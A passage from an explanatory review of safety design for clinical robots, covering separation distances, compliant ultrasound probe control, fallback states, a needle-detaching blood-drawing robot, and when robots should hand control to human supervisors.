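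A separate monitor can also override the main controller and stop the robot. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) considers what happens if speech recognition misses a patient's request to stop. It recommends several ways to stop the robot, including voice, screen and a manual control. At least one should be safety-rated and independent of the user interface.

### The separation distance

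Factories have a well-established rule for keeping a moving robot away from people. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, set it out in 2016 in a specification called ISO/TS 15066. The robot must start to stop when a person comes closer than

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the robot's reaction time and T_s the time it then takes to stop. Suppose a delivery robot is driving at 1 m/s towards someone who approaches at 1.6 m/s, a usual assumption for walking speed. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops 0.5 seconds later.

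| Term | What it allows for | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 0.96 m |
| v_r T_r | The robot's movement before it brakes | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance | 0.25 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.05 m |
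| S | Total | 2.31 m |

C is large here because a laser scanner near the floor detects legs, and an outstretched arm can reach most of a metre in front of them. The rule assumes both measurement errors are at their worst in the same direction, so it adds them in full, giving 0.15 m. Combining them as independent random errors would give 0.11 m. Neither allowance covers a person the scanner misses altogether, such as someone who steps out from behind a parked bed.

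The rule suits a delivery robot because stopping early only delays it. The robot can also slow down to pass people at closer range. At 0.3 m/s, with the same brakes, the distance falls to 1.45 m. Someone may still walk into a stopped robot, but the robot adds no speed to the collision.

A robot that has to touch the patient cannot follow the rule or stay outside the patient's reachable set. An ultrasound arm that stops within 0.15 seconds of a person's movement would have to stay at least 1.6 m/s × 0.15 s = 0.24 m above the skin, however slowly it moved.

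### Which standards apply

The current standard for factories is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), usually called ISO 10218-2. It incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 and has a binding annex on separation distance. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the standard covers three ways for people and robots to share a space: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot keeps its distance, or the robot limits its power and force so that contact causes no injury. The third way distinguishes between clamping a body part and pushing it aside. A patient lying on a bed cannot move away from a probe that presses from above, so the stricter case, clamping, is the relevant one.

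These numbers still do not transfer to patients. The 2016 specification allowed up to 110 N when a machine clamps a worker's abdomen, many times the force that some ultrasound robots treat as an emergency. ISO wrote the standard for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. The scope of Part 1, in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes medical robots, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. Part 2 also excludes medical uses and the healthcare of a person.

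Other standards cover clinical robots according to their purpose. IEC 80601-2-77 applies to robotic surgical equipment, and IEC 80601-2-78 to medical robots that rehabilitate patients or compensate for lost movement, including therapeutic exoskeletons. Both add to IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, which also applies to medical robots outside these two categories, such as an ultrasound robot. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots that are not medical devices, such as mobile servants. A hospital delivery robot is closer to a personal care robot than to a factory robot, but its designers can still use the distance calculation.

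### A probe that gives way

When contact is unavoidable, the robot can yield to the patient's movement. In compliant control, software makes the arm behave like a spring and a damper:

F = kx + bv

F is the force the arm adds to its planned contact force, x is how far the patient has pushed the probe back, and v is the speed of that movement. The designer chooses the stiffness k and the damping b.

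Suppose a probe rests on the abdomen with a force of 3 N, and the patient moves 10 mm towards it, slowly enough for damping to be negligible. The tissue takes up part of the 10 mm by compressing, and the robot takes up the rest by giving way. If t is the stiffness of the tissue, the added force is

ΔF = 10 × kt/(k + t)

with the stiffnesses in newtons per millimetre. For the abdomen, take t = 0.374, which Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Adaptive Robotic Ultrasound Probe Control for Tissue Exploration and Continuous Task-Relevant Visualization*, measured on a mannequin. The last column uses the stiffer gelatin.

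| Robot setting | Abdomen: probe gives way by | Abdomen: total force | Gelatin: total force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff, k = 5 N/mm | 0.7 mm | 6.5 N | 12.2 N |
| Soft, k = 0.2 N/mm | 6.5 mm | 4.3 N | 4.7 N |

The soft setting also helps if the patient moves 10 mm away. The force on the abdomen then falls to 1.7 N and the probe stays in contact with the skin, while the stiff arm loses contact. If the patient pushes the probe back quickly, the damper adds to the force. With b = 0.02 N·s/mm, it adds 1 N at 50 mm per second.

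Softness makes the arm less precise. If the probe's cable pulls on the arm with a force of 1 N, the soft arm drifts by 5 mm and the stiff one by 0.2 mm. A designer might therefore make the arm soft in the direction it presses and stiff sideways, where precision matters for the image.

Another solution is to mount the whole robot on the patient. *Beyond hospital reach* (2025) describes a light ultrasound robot that straps to the abdomen. Researchers tested it in a Beijing hospital on 11 people for each of three views. The base of such a robot rises and falls with the body, so much of the body's movement does not affect the contact between probe and skin.

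### Contact force in recent ultrasound robots

Jeong and colleagues' robot measures the contact force and moves the probe to correct it. They tested this on a mannequin by filling an inflatable tube under its abdominal pad from a syringe, which pushed the surface up within a few seconds. The correction did not lower the peak force, which rose by 0.83 N with the correction on and 0.74 N with it off, but the force returned to normal faster with it on (0.23 against 0.13 N per second). The correction has a time constant of 12 seconds, so on this tissue an excess of 1 N moves the probe back at only about 0.2 mm per second. This suits a slowly filling bladder but is far too slow for a cough.

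A supervisor separate from the force control therefore monitors for larger forces. Above 4.5 N it blocks any command to press harder, and at 5 N it makes the probe retreat. The probe also retreats if commands stop arriving. With the probe holding 4 N, four of five syringe injections pushed the force past 5 N. The retreat started each time, but the force stayed above 5 N for 0.12 to 1.19 seconds and took 1.0 to 1.4 seconds to fall below 4.5 N. The 5 N limit therefore triggers a response but does not cap the force a patient could feel.

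Foster and colleagues chose very different values. Their robot maintains a force of 15 N, and a safety stop ends the run if the force exceeds 30 N. The robot has no force sensor, so it estimates the force from the torques in its joints. Compared with a scale's readings, the estimate was typically off by 0.41 N and at most by 1.1 N. Errors of this size are small relative to a 30 N limit, but they would matter much more with a 5 N limit on the same robot.

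Their main aim was to cap how fast the probe turns. Turning a probe to improve the image presses one edge into the skin before the next image shows the result. They assumed that turning changes the force by at most 40 N per radian, and they allowed a change of up to 0.5 N over 0.1 seconds. Without force control, the probe could therefore turn at up to 0.5/(40 × 0.1) = 0.125 radians per second, or about 7° per second. Force control cancels part of the change as it happens, which raises the limit to 0.183 radians per second, or about 10° per second.

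On gelatin, a controller that enforced this limit lowered the peak force error by 2.3 N compared with one that turned at up to 34° per second, but took 0.94 seconds longer to achieve half the improvement in the image. On the back of one volunteer's knee, the difference in peak error was 5.9 N. A fixed cap of about 11° per second controlled the force as well as the more elaborate controller and was slightly faster, which supports using the simpler protection.

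Force also rises when the probe's contact point moves, which happens as an abdominal probe rolls on its curved face. *Contact-Aware Impedance Controller for Robot-Assisted Ultrasound Imaging* (Arefin and Tiryaki, 2026) locates that point in the ultrasound image and applies compliant control there. On an agar model, this cut the largest force from 31.56 to 20.09 N. The image also shows when the probe has left the skin, and the robot can then safely zero its force sensor to remove a bias.

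Some robots limit only the force they command, as the abdominal scanner in *Visuotactile and Explicitly Force-Controlled Robotic Ultrasound for Abdominal Volumetric Reconstruction* (2026) does. This protects against a faulty command but not against a patient who sits up into the probe. A force limit also doesn't account for the contact area, which affects the pressure on the skin. A force of 5 N spread over 10 square centimetres gives a pressure of 5 kilopascals, but if the probe tilts onto an edge of 1 square centimetre, the pressure rises to 50 kilopascals.

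Researchers have not agreed on a force limit. Qin and colleagues cite one robot that holds 2 N and another that stays between 1 and 8 N, and say that designers usually choose the force from experience. They distinguish the minimum force for a usable image, the maximum that avoids injury, and the force a patient finds comfortable, which varies between people and parts of the body. In *A-SEE2.0* (2025), a robot scanned the forearms of three volunteers and mostly kept the force within 0.5 N of its target. Two volunteers reported no pain, and the third reported pain of 1.67 out of 10.

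### When stopping is not safe

A fallback state is the condition a robot moves to when it can no longer continue safely. Industrial robots usually stop in place. But a clinical robot may be inside a patient or holding them up, and stopping can then injure them.

| Situation | Hold still | Go limp | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a breathing patient's liver | The liver slides against a fixed needle and may tear | The needle can move with the liver if its holder is light | Removes the needle, but loses the target and may let the track bleed |
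| Jaws closed on a bleeding vessel | Keeps the vessel shut, but may pull on it as tissue moves | Bleeding restarts | Bleeding restarts, and the vessel may tear |
| Exoskeleton supporting a standing patient | Keeps the knees from folding, but the patient may topple | The patient may collapse | Impossible while the patient is strapped in |

A needle can pull on tissue even when the robot tries to follow the tissue's movement. The robot in *Towards Motion Compensation in Autonomous Robotic Subretinal Injections* (2024) matched movements of 50 and 100 micrometres, but with a delay. Once the needle had entered the retina, it also tethered the tissue and restricted its movement. The researchers propose predicting motion from breathing and heartbeat, but that prediction could fail when the robot needs a fallback.

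Before the needle touches the skin, the robot can back away. Once the needle is inside, the safest response is often to stop driving it forward and stop resisting sideways movement, so that the needle can tilt with the organ. When the movement has settled, the robot can withdraw the needle along its own path. If a limp arm would rest its weight on the needle, holding still may be safer.

In *Towards Vacuum-Assisted Robotic Needle Interventions* (2026), the robot enters an abort state if it cannot find a valid target, loses the target before inserting the needle, or violates a safety condition. The abort state blocks the needle and the pump, which works well before insertion. But if a safety condition is violated while the needle is inside, the block would prevent the robot from withdrawing it, and someone would have to remove it by hand. In normal operation, the robot stops its suction pump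 before retracting the needle. An emergency withdrawal needs the same order, because suction could pull tissue along with the needle.

A robot can also withdraw a needle only partway. The robot in *A Deep Learning-Driven Autonomous System for Retinal Vein Cannulation* (2025), tested on chicken embryos, punctures a tiny vein. If an attempt fails, the robot pulls the needle back by two-fifths of the puncture depth (0.2 mm after a 0.5 mm push, for example) and tries again. The researchers chose that fraction by experiment because it relieves stress on the needle without removing it from the vein.

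If something goes wrong while a robot is gripping a bleeding vessel, its jaws should keep their grip while its arm yields to the movement of the tissue. A spring or a ratchet can hold the jaws shut if the power fails, whereas jaws that need a running motor would open. Once a clip seals the vessel, the robot can open the jaws and withdraw. Before the jaws have closed on anything, it can withdraw at once. The software therefore has to know which phase the operation is in, but Yee and colleagues' phase detector usually got this wrong with an unfamiliar endoscope. If the phase is uncertain, keeping the grip is probably safer, provided the grip is gentle.

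If an 80 kg patient wearing an exoskeleton stands with bent knees, so that their weight acts 5 cm behind the knee joints, the legs and the device must together supply about 80 × 9.8 × 0.05 = 39 newton-metres. If the motors go limp, a patient with paralysed legs cannot replace the lost torque, and the knees fold. Locking the joints prevents this while both feet are on the floor, but locking them in the middle of a step leaves the patient balanced on one leg, so the device should normally finish putting the foot down first. The joints can also resist movement strongly without locking, which lets the patient sink slowly into a chair, where the motors can safely go limp.

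Tourk and colleagues' ankle exoskeleton could safely switch off during unfamiliar movements because its wearers supported their own weight. If a device for paralysed patients did the same, the wearer could fall.

### A blood-drawing robot that detaches its needle

In August 2026, the FDA authorised the Aletta, a robot from the Dutch company Vitestro that draws blood from an adult's arm without a person's hands on the device. It finds a vein with infrared light and ultrasound, inserts the needle, fills the tubes and applies a bandage. A trained supervisor can oversee up to three robots at once.

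The Aletta blood-drawing robot does not insert a needle if it finds no suitable vein. According to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), this happened with 110 of 1,743 patients (6%) in a trial at three Dutch clinics, and staff drew their blood instead. The Medical Futurist's *What Really Happens When a Robot Draws Your Blood*, relying on the company's account, reports that the patient can pause or stop the procedure until the needle goes in. After that, the patient or the supervisor can abort it with an emergency button.

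If the patient moves too much during the draw, the needle automatically detaches and the draw stops. Detaching the needle prevents the robot from dragging it through the arm, which could still happen if the robot only held still. Other sensors can pause the procedure and alert the supervisor. The FDA's announcement doesn't say how much movement triggers detachment, how long detachment takes or how often it happens.

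In the trial, the first needle succeeded in 94.5% of the 1,633 patients in whom the robot tried. Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of draws, and all were mild, most commonly a faint or similar reaction. These results are reassuring about the device as a whole, but they do not show how well the detaching needle works. A faint would test it, because the patient may slump and pull the arm away, but a rate of 0.6% means the trial had only about ten adverse events of any kind.

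### Needless stops, and responding in stages

An unnecessary stop can also harm the patient. If the Aletta's needle detaches because of a harmless twitch, the patient may need a second puncture. According to the mammography hazard analysis, a stop while the robot is positioning an arm can leave the patient held in an uncomfortable, half-finished posture. The analysis recommends guided steps for recovery. Each time a biopsy robot pauses, the needle stays in the body longer. Staff who see many needless stops may raise the limit or switch the monitor off.

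A low rate of needless stops adds up over a procedure. If a monitor has a 1% chance of stopping the robot needlessly in any minute, it will do so at least once in 18% of 20-minute scans. At 5% a minute, it will do so in 64% of them.

Designers can reduce this harm by making the first responses mild. A robot might slow down when a reading looks doubtful, stop pressing harder when the force approaches its limit, retreat a few millimetres when the force exceeds it, and shut down only if that fails. A false alarm at the first stage then delays the procedure by a few seconds. Jeong and colleagues' supervisor partly follows this approach, with one response at 4.5 N and another at 5 N. In one test on a model bladder, the force reached 5.07 N and the probe retreated, but the robot kept the bladder in view and continued. A robot inserting a needle can respond mildly by waiting. *Integrated Respiratory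 Sensing and Gated Control for Autonomous Needle Insertion* (Huang, Bohley and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that times its needle movements to quiet breathing and detects abnormal breaths, so it could skip one advance instead of abandoning the biopsy.

Working farther from the force limit also prevents needless stops. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, most injections triggered a retreat when the probe pressed with 4 N, but at every lower force tested, the peak force stayed below even the 4.5 N warning level. If 3 N gives a good enough image, using it widens the margin without changing the limit.

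Each stage must be gentle, because one protection can set off another. While Foster and colleagues were positioning the probe on their volunteer, some attempts ended at the 30 N safety stop, often because the probe had reached its tilt limit and abruptly stopped turning. Slowing the rotation gradually before the tilt limit might have avoided both the abrupt halt and the safety stop.

Staged responses help less when danger develops quickly. If a cough moves the abdomen at 100 mm per second against a probe that does not yield, and the tissue stiffness is 0.374 N/mm, the force rises by 37 N per second and goes from 4.5 to 5 N in about 13 milliseconds. The strongest response must therefore be able to start without waiting for the milder ones to finish. The milder stages also need a time limit, because a robot that creeps along for several minutes with a needle in the patient has not resolved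 the problem. When the limit is reached, the robot should move to its fallback state and call someone.

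## Handing control to a human

A handover can start when the robot requests help or when a supervisor steps in unprompted. Supervisors fail to catch errors when they look elsewhere or react too late, and a robot cannot request help with errors that its software does not detect.

### Who starts the handover

A supervisor who decides when to step in has to watch the robot continuously and predict what it will do next. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, by Thompson, Koe and colleagues, calls this a large burden. Slow movement reduces it by giving the supervisor more time to react. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes a robot that cuts away part of a kidney at no more than 2 mm per second. At that speed, a tool heading the wrong way takes 3 seconds to cross a 6 mm margin. The arm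 begins to stop within 8 milliseconds of the supervisor's command, so the supervisor has nearly all of the 3 seconds to notice the error, decide and act. At 5 mm per second, the speed the robot may use near tissue that it isn't touching, the tool would cross the same margin in 1.2 seconds. An assistant can also cut the power to the electrosurgical tool by pulling out its cable.

If the robot requests the handover, the supervisor can do other work until then, but the patient depends on the robot to detect its own failures. A robot can also let people intervene without being asked, as the blood-drawing robot Aletta does by combining alerts with an emergency button.

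### When asking is worth it

A robot should ask for help when

p × C_f > C_a

where p is the probability that it will fail if it continues, C_f is the cost of that failure and C_a is the cost of asking. Suppose a failed needle puncture costs as much as 20 minutes of a nurse's time, and a request costs 1 minute. The robot should then ask whenever its probability of failure exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

This assumes that the nurse always succeeds. If the nurse fails with probability h, asking only helps by the difference, and the rule becomes

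(p − h) × C_f > C_a

With a difficult vein, the robot might fail 8% of the time and the nurse 6%. Asking the nurse saves 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 minutes on average but takes 1 minute, so the robot should continue, even though its 8% failure rate is above the earlier threshold.

False alarms add to the cost of asking because they distract the supervisor. While a surgeon deals with a needless request, something may go wrong with another patient or another robot. Thompson, Koe and colleagues therefore look for the threshold that minimises

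missed failures + r × false alarms

where r is the probability that a false alarm leads to a failure somewhere else. If r is 0.1, ten false alarms count as much as one missed failure. The researchers do not measure r and say that the right balance depends on the setting. Their formula also gives needed requests no cost, although these take up the supervisor's time too.

### Forty trials on chicken and beef

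Thompson, Koe and colleagues tested a da Vinci research robot that could ask a human to take over as it gripped a piece of meat and pulled it into a target shape. Five neural networks, trained on the same 11,566 simulated movements of a box-shaped object, each proposed the next movement, and the robot carried out the average. With a good grip and a simple target, the robot succeeded in all 20 preliminary trials on chicken. It succeeded in only one of 15 harder trials, which involved a poor grip, a piece with an unfamiliar shape, or a fold that needed two different movements in sequence.

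The variance among the five proposals was a poor guide to which trials would fail. The change in variance after the first movement was much better:

u = V₁ − V₀

where V₀ is the variance before the first movement and V₁ the variance after it. In successful trials, the variance usually fell more. The researchers used 30 trials to set a threshold of −0.310 for the variance in position, and the robot requested help if the variance fell by less than that. For example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 gives u = −0.5, and the robot continues. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 gives u = −0.1, and it asks. The request comes after a single movement, before the robot has pulled the tissue far.

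They then ran 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef, with these results for the position threshold:

| | Robot asked for help | Robot continued |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone would have failed | 19 needed requests | 2 missed failures |
| Robot alone would have succeeded | 4 false alarms | 15 correct decisions |

After each request, a person finished the task by remote control. The success rate rose from 47.5% (19 of 40) for the robot alone to 95% (38 of 40) for the robot and person together. The person completed 23 of the 38 successful trials. Handing over every trial might have raised success to 100%, so it is fairer to compare the detector with the same number of requests made at random. If the person always succeeds, 23 random requests would catch about 12 of the robot's 21 failures and give a success rate of about 78%. By this estimate, the detector itself contributed about 17 of the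 47.5 percentage points gained.

The paper also reports that the robot could still work autonomously in 78.9% of trials, but this percentage covers only the 19 trials in which it needed no help. It succeeded in 15 of those, which is 37.5% of all 40 trials.

The researchers also tried a threshold on the variance in rotation, which missed 2 failures and raised 8 false alarms. A robot that asked for help when either threshold was crossed missed 1 failure but raised 9 false alarms. The formula above gives 2 + 4r for the position threshold and 1 + 9r for the combination, so the combination is better if r is below 0.2, meaning that fewer than one false alarm in five causes a failure elsewhere. The right choice therefore depends on how busy the supervisor is, which the robot's sensors do not measure.

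The position threshold was set on chicken, but it gave the right answer in 18 of 20 trials on beef and 16 of 20 on chicken. It did worse on a new task in which a person steered the left arm and the robot controlled the right. In ten trials, it produced seven requests when only one was needed. The rotation threshold had raised more false alarms with one arm, but on the new task it produced only one request, which was needed. A team could not have known in advance which threshold would suit the new task, so it would have to test the thresholds for each task and probably reset them.

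These were small trials on dead tissue, and success meant only that the tissue reached the target shape. A robot could tear living tissue while moving it into that shape.

### Comparing the robot with the surgeon

The developers of STAR, the robot that later stitched bowel in live pigs, had already tested a way for it to share control with a human operator. In *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018), the robot and an operator used an electrical tool to cut a pattern into pig fat while blood hid part of the pattern. The researchers first measured how accurately each followed the pattern alone. They used the results to build a model of confidence in each, and divided control according to the two models. Compared with manual cutting, shared control improved accuracy by 6.4% and reduced the operator's working time to 44% of the manual time.

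Krieger told Maryland Today that the method gives control to the robot or the surgeon, whichever can perform the next step better, with the human always in ultimate control. This resembles the p − h rule. When blood hides the pattern from the camera, handing over makes sense only if the surgeon can still judge where the line runs.

*Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) reports results for stitching with a similar method. STAR placed 94.74% of stitches accurately by itself and 98.1% with 25% human intervention. If the 25% refers to stitches, a person stepped in 25 times per 100 stitches to prevent about 3.4 errors, or roughly seven times per error. Stepping in that often is probably worthwhile in bowel surgery, where a bad stitch can leak, but it would not be for a robot that picks up pieces of carrot.

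### A feeding robot that counts the user's effort

A feeding robot's mistakes are usually cheap, but its user may be tired of answering questions. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a robot that weighs the two. It has six ways of spearing food with a fork, and when it is unsure which to use, it can ask the user to choose. It asks when

G > w × L

where L is the workload that the question is predicted to cause, w is a scaling factor, and G is the gap between an optimistic estimate for the second-best method and a pessimistic estimate for the best one.

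Suppose the robot estimates that one method works 70% of the time and another 60%. With a familiar food, each estimate might be off by 5 percentage points, so G = 0.65 − 0.65 = 0 and the robot acts by itself. With an unfamiliar food, each might be off by 25 points, so G = 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. If w is 0.8 and L is 0.4, the threshold is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the robot asks because G is higher. After several questions in a row, L might rise to 0.6, which raises the threshold to 0.48, so the robot tries the food without asking.

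To predict the workload of answering a robot's questions, the researchers ran an online study with 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with mobility limitations, and 3 occupational therapists who simulated having them. Participants answered a question every minute or two, in some rounds while adding numbers or transcribing a video, and rated the effort.

Nineteen people then used the real robot with banana, carrot and melon. Its success was 26% higher than with a robot that never asked, and the users' workload rose 47% less than with a robot that always asked. The robot mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork. Eighteen of the 19 users had no mobility limitations. The other, who had multiple sclerosis, rated the workload as low for all three versions. The researchers suggest that this person was used to asking for help every day, or that the questions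 were easy.

Predicting the user's workload can also make the robot ask for help too rarely. In simulation, with the workload model trained on people without limitations, the robot asked about 87% of the food items and its average success was 67%. With the model trained on people with limitations and the therapists, it asked about only 33% and its success fell to 34%, close to the 29% of a robot that never asked. Yet the second group had rated the questions as only slightly more work on average than the first group had (0.40 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1). A model of an average user could therefore keep the robot from asking some people who would gladly help it. Letting each user adjust w would be a simple improvement.

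### Newer failure detectors

Disagreement among models does not reveal an error that they all share. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls this disagreement an indirect signal of failure and uses the camera images instead. A network learns from successful demonstrations how the image should change after a series of commanded movements. If the real image does not fit closely enough, the software raises an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from other successful runs.

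The researchers tested the detector on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a da Vinci research robot, with 20 kinds of failure such as a dropped ring, a slipping needle and a frozen camera. Using the camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Over four trainings from different random starts, it averaged 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms. The researchers had provoked 230 of the 320 failures themselves, so the mix may differ from what a surgeon would encounter. In replayed recordings, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began.

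A detector that warns before a failure would give a supervisor more time. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a robot that steers a guidewire and catheter from a vein in the neck to a large vein at the top of the brain. At each step, a network estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next 20 control steps, or about 2.7 seconds. In simulation, it detected at least 99.3% of failures, with false alarms in 0.8% to 6.7% of cases. One of its inputs is how far through the run the robot is, so part of this success may come from detecting runs that were about to exceed their time limit.

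In 3D-printed models of the veins, the robot reached its target in 14 of 20 runs. The estimated risk rose before the failures, but it was also high during some successful runs. A threshold that worked in simulation would therefore have caused needless handovers on the physical robot. The researchers list this poorer calibration as one of the problems to solve before preclinical tests.

### How quickly people take over

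In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) measured how drivers took control of a simulated car from a da Vinci surgical console, so the evidence for surgery is indirect. Fifteen drivers sat with their heads outside the console and typed on a phone while the car drove itself. When an alarm sounded, they had to take control. In two of the four scenarios, a pedestrian stepped out and the car would reach them in 3 seconds. In the other two, the alarm was false.

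Takeover time did not predict who would crash. Drivers first moved the controls after 2.7 seconds on average in runs without a collision and after 2.82 seconds in runs with one. A takeover of 2.7 seconds would leave only 0.3 seconds to avoid the pedestrian. Drivers who scored better on questions about the scene had fewer collisions in the last two scenarios, though the link was not statistically significant over all four. With practice, their scores improved but their takeover times did not. The researchers conclude that understanding the situation matters more than touching the controls quickly. The evidence is only suggestive, because drivers answered the questions after each run and a crash may have affected their memory of it.

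Collisions, mostly with the kerb, increased in the scenario that combined a false alarm with an oncoming car. The robot's original plan was safe, so the handover itself caused this harm, which is what r stands for.

People take longer when nothing is urgent. Levendovics and colleagues cite driving research in which planned takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Control can also be imprecise at first. In an experiment described by R&D World, drivers steered differently for a period after taking back control. This evidence is indirect too, but a surgeon could have a similar problem if the console handles no longer match the instruments' positions. Software can line them up before it transfers control.

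Measurements from surgical robotics mostly concern a different kind of takeover, called emergency undocking, in which the team must detach the robot to reach the patient. In simulated cardiac arrests reported in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams took an average of 58.2 seconds to start chest compressions in the first round and 31.8 seconds in the third. Undocking alone took 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci robot and 41.0 seconds with another system.

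*Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* reports a study by Zattoni and colleagues in which teams practised switching from robotic prostate surgery to open surgery. Over 20 simulations, the time they needed to switch fell by 55.2%, and slower switches involved more errors. Most errors came from not having a clear sequence of tasks, and many from people getting in one another's way or contaminating sterile equipment. *When seconds matter* describes work by Bludevich and colleagues in which checklists and training helped teams complete the critical steps more consistently.

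Hospitals have reason to practise emergency undocking. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) report in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* that about 1% of robotic operations are converted to another method and that no standard undocking protocol is widely used. *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team* surveyed 25 nursing staff at a Brazilian hospital, 7 of whom had experienced an emergency undocking, mainly because of power failures or an unstable system.

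In these emergencies, the surgeon had been controlling the robot and already knew what it was doing. A surgeon taking over from an autonomous robot would first have to work that out, and none of the surgical studies above timed this step.

### Ignored alarms and misplaced trust

When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. If a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 procedures, a detector with the rates that Huang and colleagues reported would catch 9 or 10 of the failures, but it would also raise about 25 false alarms in the 990 successful procedures. Only about 28% of its alarms would be real. In the trials on chicken and beef, 83% of requests were needed, largely because the robot would have failed in more than half of the trials.

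Staff who hear mostly false alarms may start to dismiss them or respond late, a problem called alarm fatigue. If a supervisor dismisses one real alarm in five, a detector that catches 95.6% of failures protects the patient from only 76% of them. A test with 40 short trials, or with recordings and no supervisor, cannot show how often supervisors would dismiss real alarms or respond late after a month of daily use.

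The opposite error is over-reliance, in which the supervisor assumes all is well as long as the robot has not asked for help. In 17 of the 40 trials, the robot continued without asking for help, and it failed in 2 of those 17 (12%). A surgeon who stopped watching during those trials would have missed both failures. Levendovics and colleagues cite driving research that found people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods and tend to trust automation too much.

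The drilling robot in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) tracks the surgeon's eyes and adds force to the drill while the surgeon's gaze shows concentration on the task. When the gaze wanders, the robot gradually stops adding force and leaves the drilling to the surgeon, but it continues to prevent sideways movement. Eye tracking would not detect a surgeon who looks straight at the drill while thinking about something else.

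Surgeons may also lose skill. A surgeon who oversees 200 robotic procedures a year and takes over in 5% of them would get ten chances a year to practise, all in cases that were too hard for the robot. How quickly surgeons would lose skill is unknown, because few have worked under such conditions. Hospitals could have surgeons do some routine cases by hand or use simulators, which improved speed and teamwork in the undocking studies.

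### One supervisor, several robots

When robots can request a handover, one person can oversee several of them, as with the Aletta, but two robots may need help at once. Suppose each robot occupies the supervisor 10% of the time, independently of the others. When one of three robots requests help, there is a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one of the other two also needs it then. With ten robots, the chance is 61%. A power cut or network failure could also make all of them request help at the same time.

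ThriftyDAgger, a method described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), limits a robot's requests for help to what a supervisor can handle. The robot requests help when the outputs of the models in its ensemble differ widely or when a learned estimate of the risk of failure is high. The thresholds are based on the robot's past scores. For example, if the supervisor can handle 5% of situations, the threshold can be set so that 5% of past scores exceed it.

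In a test of ThriftyDAgger, ten people played a memory game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs into holes. The robots performed better and the people scored higher in the game than with the next-best methods. According to the survey, ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate concerns failure at the task, not physical harm.

A budget for help requests also has a risk in a hospital. If patients become harder to treat and the software raises the threshold to keep requests at 5%, the robot will continue in situations where it would previously have asked for help. The hospital should then add supervisors or use fewer robots, because the patients' need for help has not fallen.

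### What a useful request contains

An alarm sound alerts the supervisor to a problem but does not explain it. A useful request states the problem, what the robot is doing, how much time is left and what the person has to decide. A blood-drawing robot could show the ultrasound image with two vessels outlined and ask which is the vein. It should add that the needle is still outside the skin, so there is no hurry.

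A narrow question is usually easier to answer than an open one. Banerjee and colleagues' online study included three kinds of question: choosing the name of a food from a list, drawing a box around it, and explaining in words why an attempt had failed. But a narrow question can mislead if the right answer isn't among the options. If both outlined vessels are arteries, a nurse who has to pick one will pick wrongly, so the list should include "neither" and an option to take over completely. The request should also show the original image, because a misplaced outline may lead the nurse to the same mistake as the software.

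In *Exploring Performance and Trust in Teleoperation*, visual cues combined with forces on the operator's hand helped non-experts detect failures of a remotely operated system. The combination also increased their sense of control and their trust in the system, though the added trust is useful only if the system is reliable. They reported more physical effort and did not complete the task faster or more accurately.

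### Until someone responds

The robot must allow for the time it takes to detect an error and for a human to take over. Suppose a robot cuts at 2 mm per second with a margin of 6 mm, its detector takes 0.98 seconds to detect an error, and the surgeon takes another 2.7 seconds to take over. (These figures come from different systems, and the takeover time is from driving.) If the robot keeps cutting until the surgeon has control, it travels 7.4 mm and passes the margin. If it stops as soon as the error is detected, it travels about 2 mm. In most cases, the robot should therefore stop cutting before it signals the surgeon to take over.

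*Physical AI* says that a robot needs a safe way to wait if a handover could take longer than the remaining safety margin allows. How it should wait depends on the phase of the procedure, because holding still can be unsafe, for example when a needle is in a moving liver. Robertshaw and colleagues' robot shows a warning when the predicted risk of failure reaches 50%. If the risk stays above 80% for six consecutive steps (about 0.8 seconds), the robot pulls the guidewire back for ten steps. The researchers call this a proof of concept, not a validated safety controller. Requiring six high readings prevents some false alarms, but takes nearly a third of the 2.7 seconds that the prediction covers.

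Designers should also plan for requests that nobody answers, since the supervisor may be with another patient or the network may have failed. The robot can repeat the call more loudly, alert a second person, and move to its fallback state after a set time. In simulations, trained teams needed 20 to 40 seconds just to undock a robot, so a fallback state that is safe for only 5 seconds doesn't allow enough time if the team has to reach the patient.

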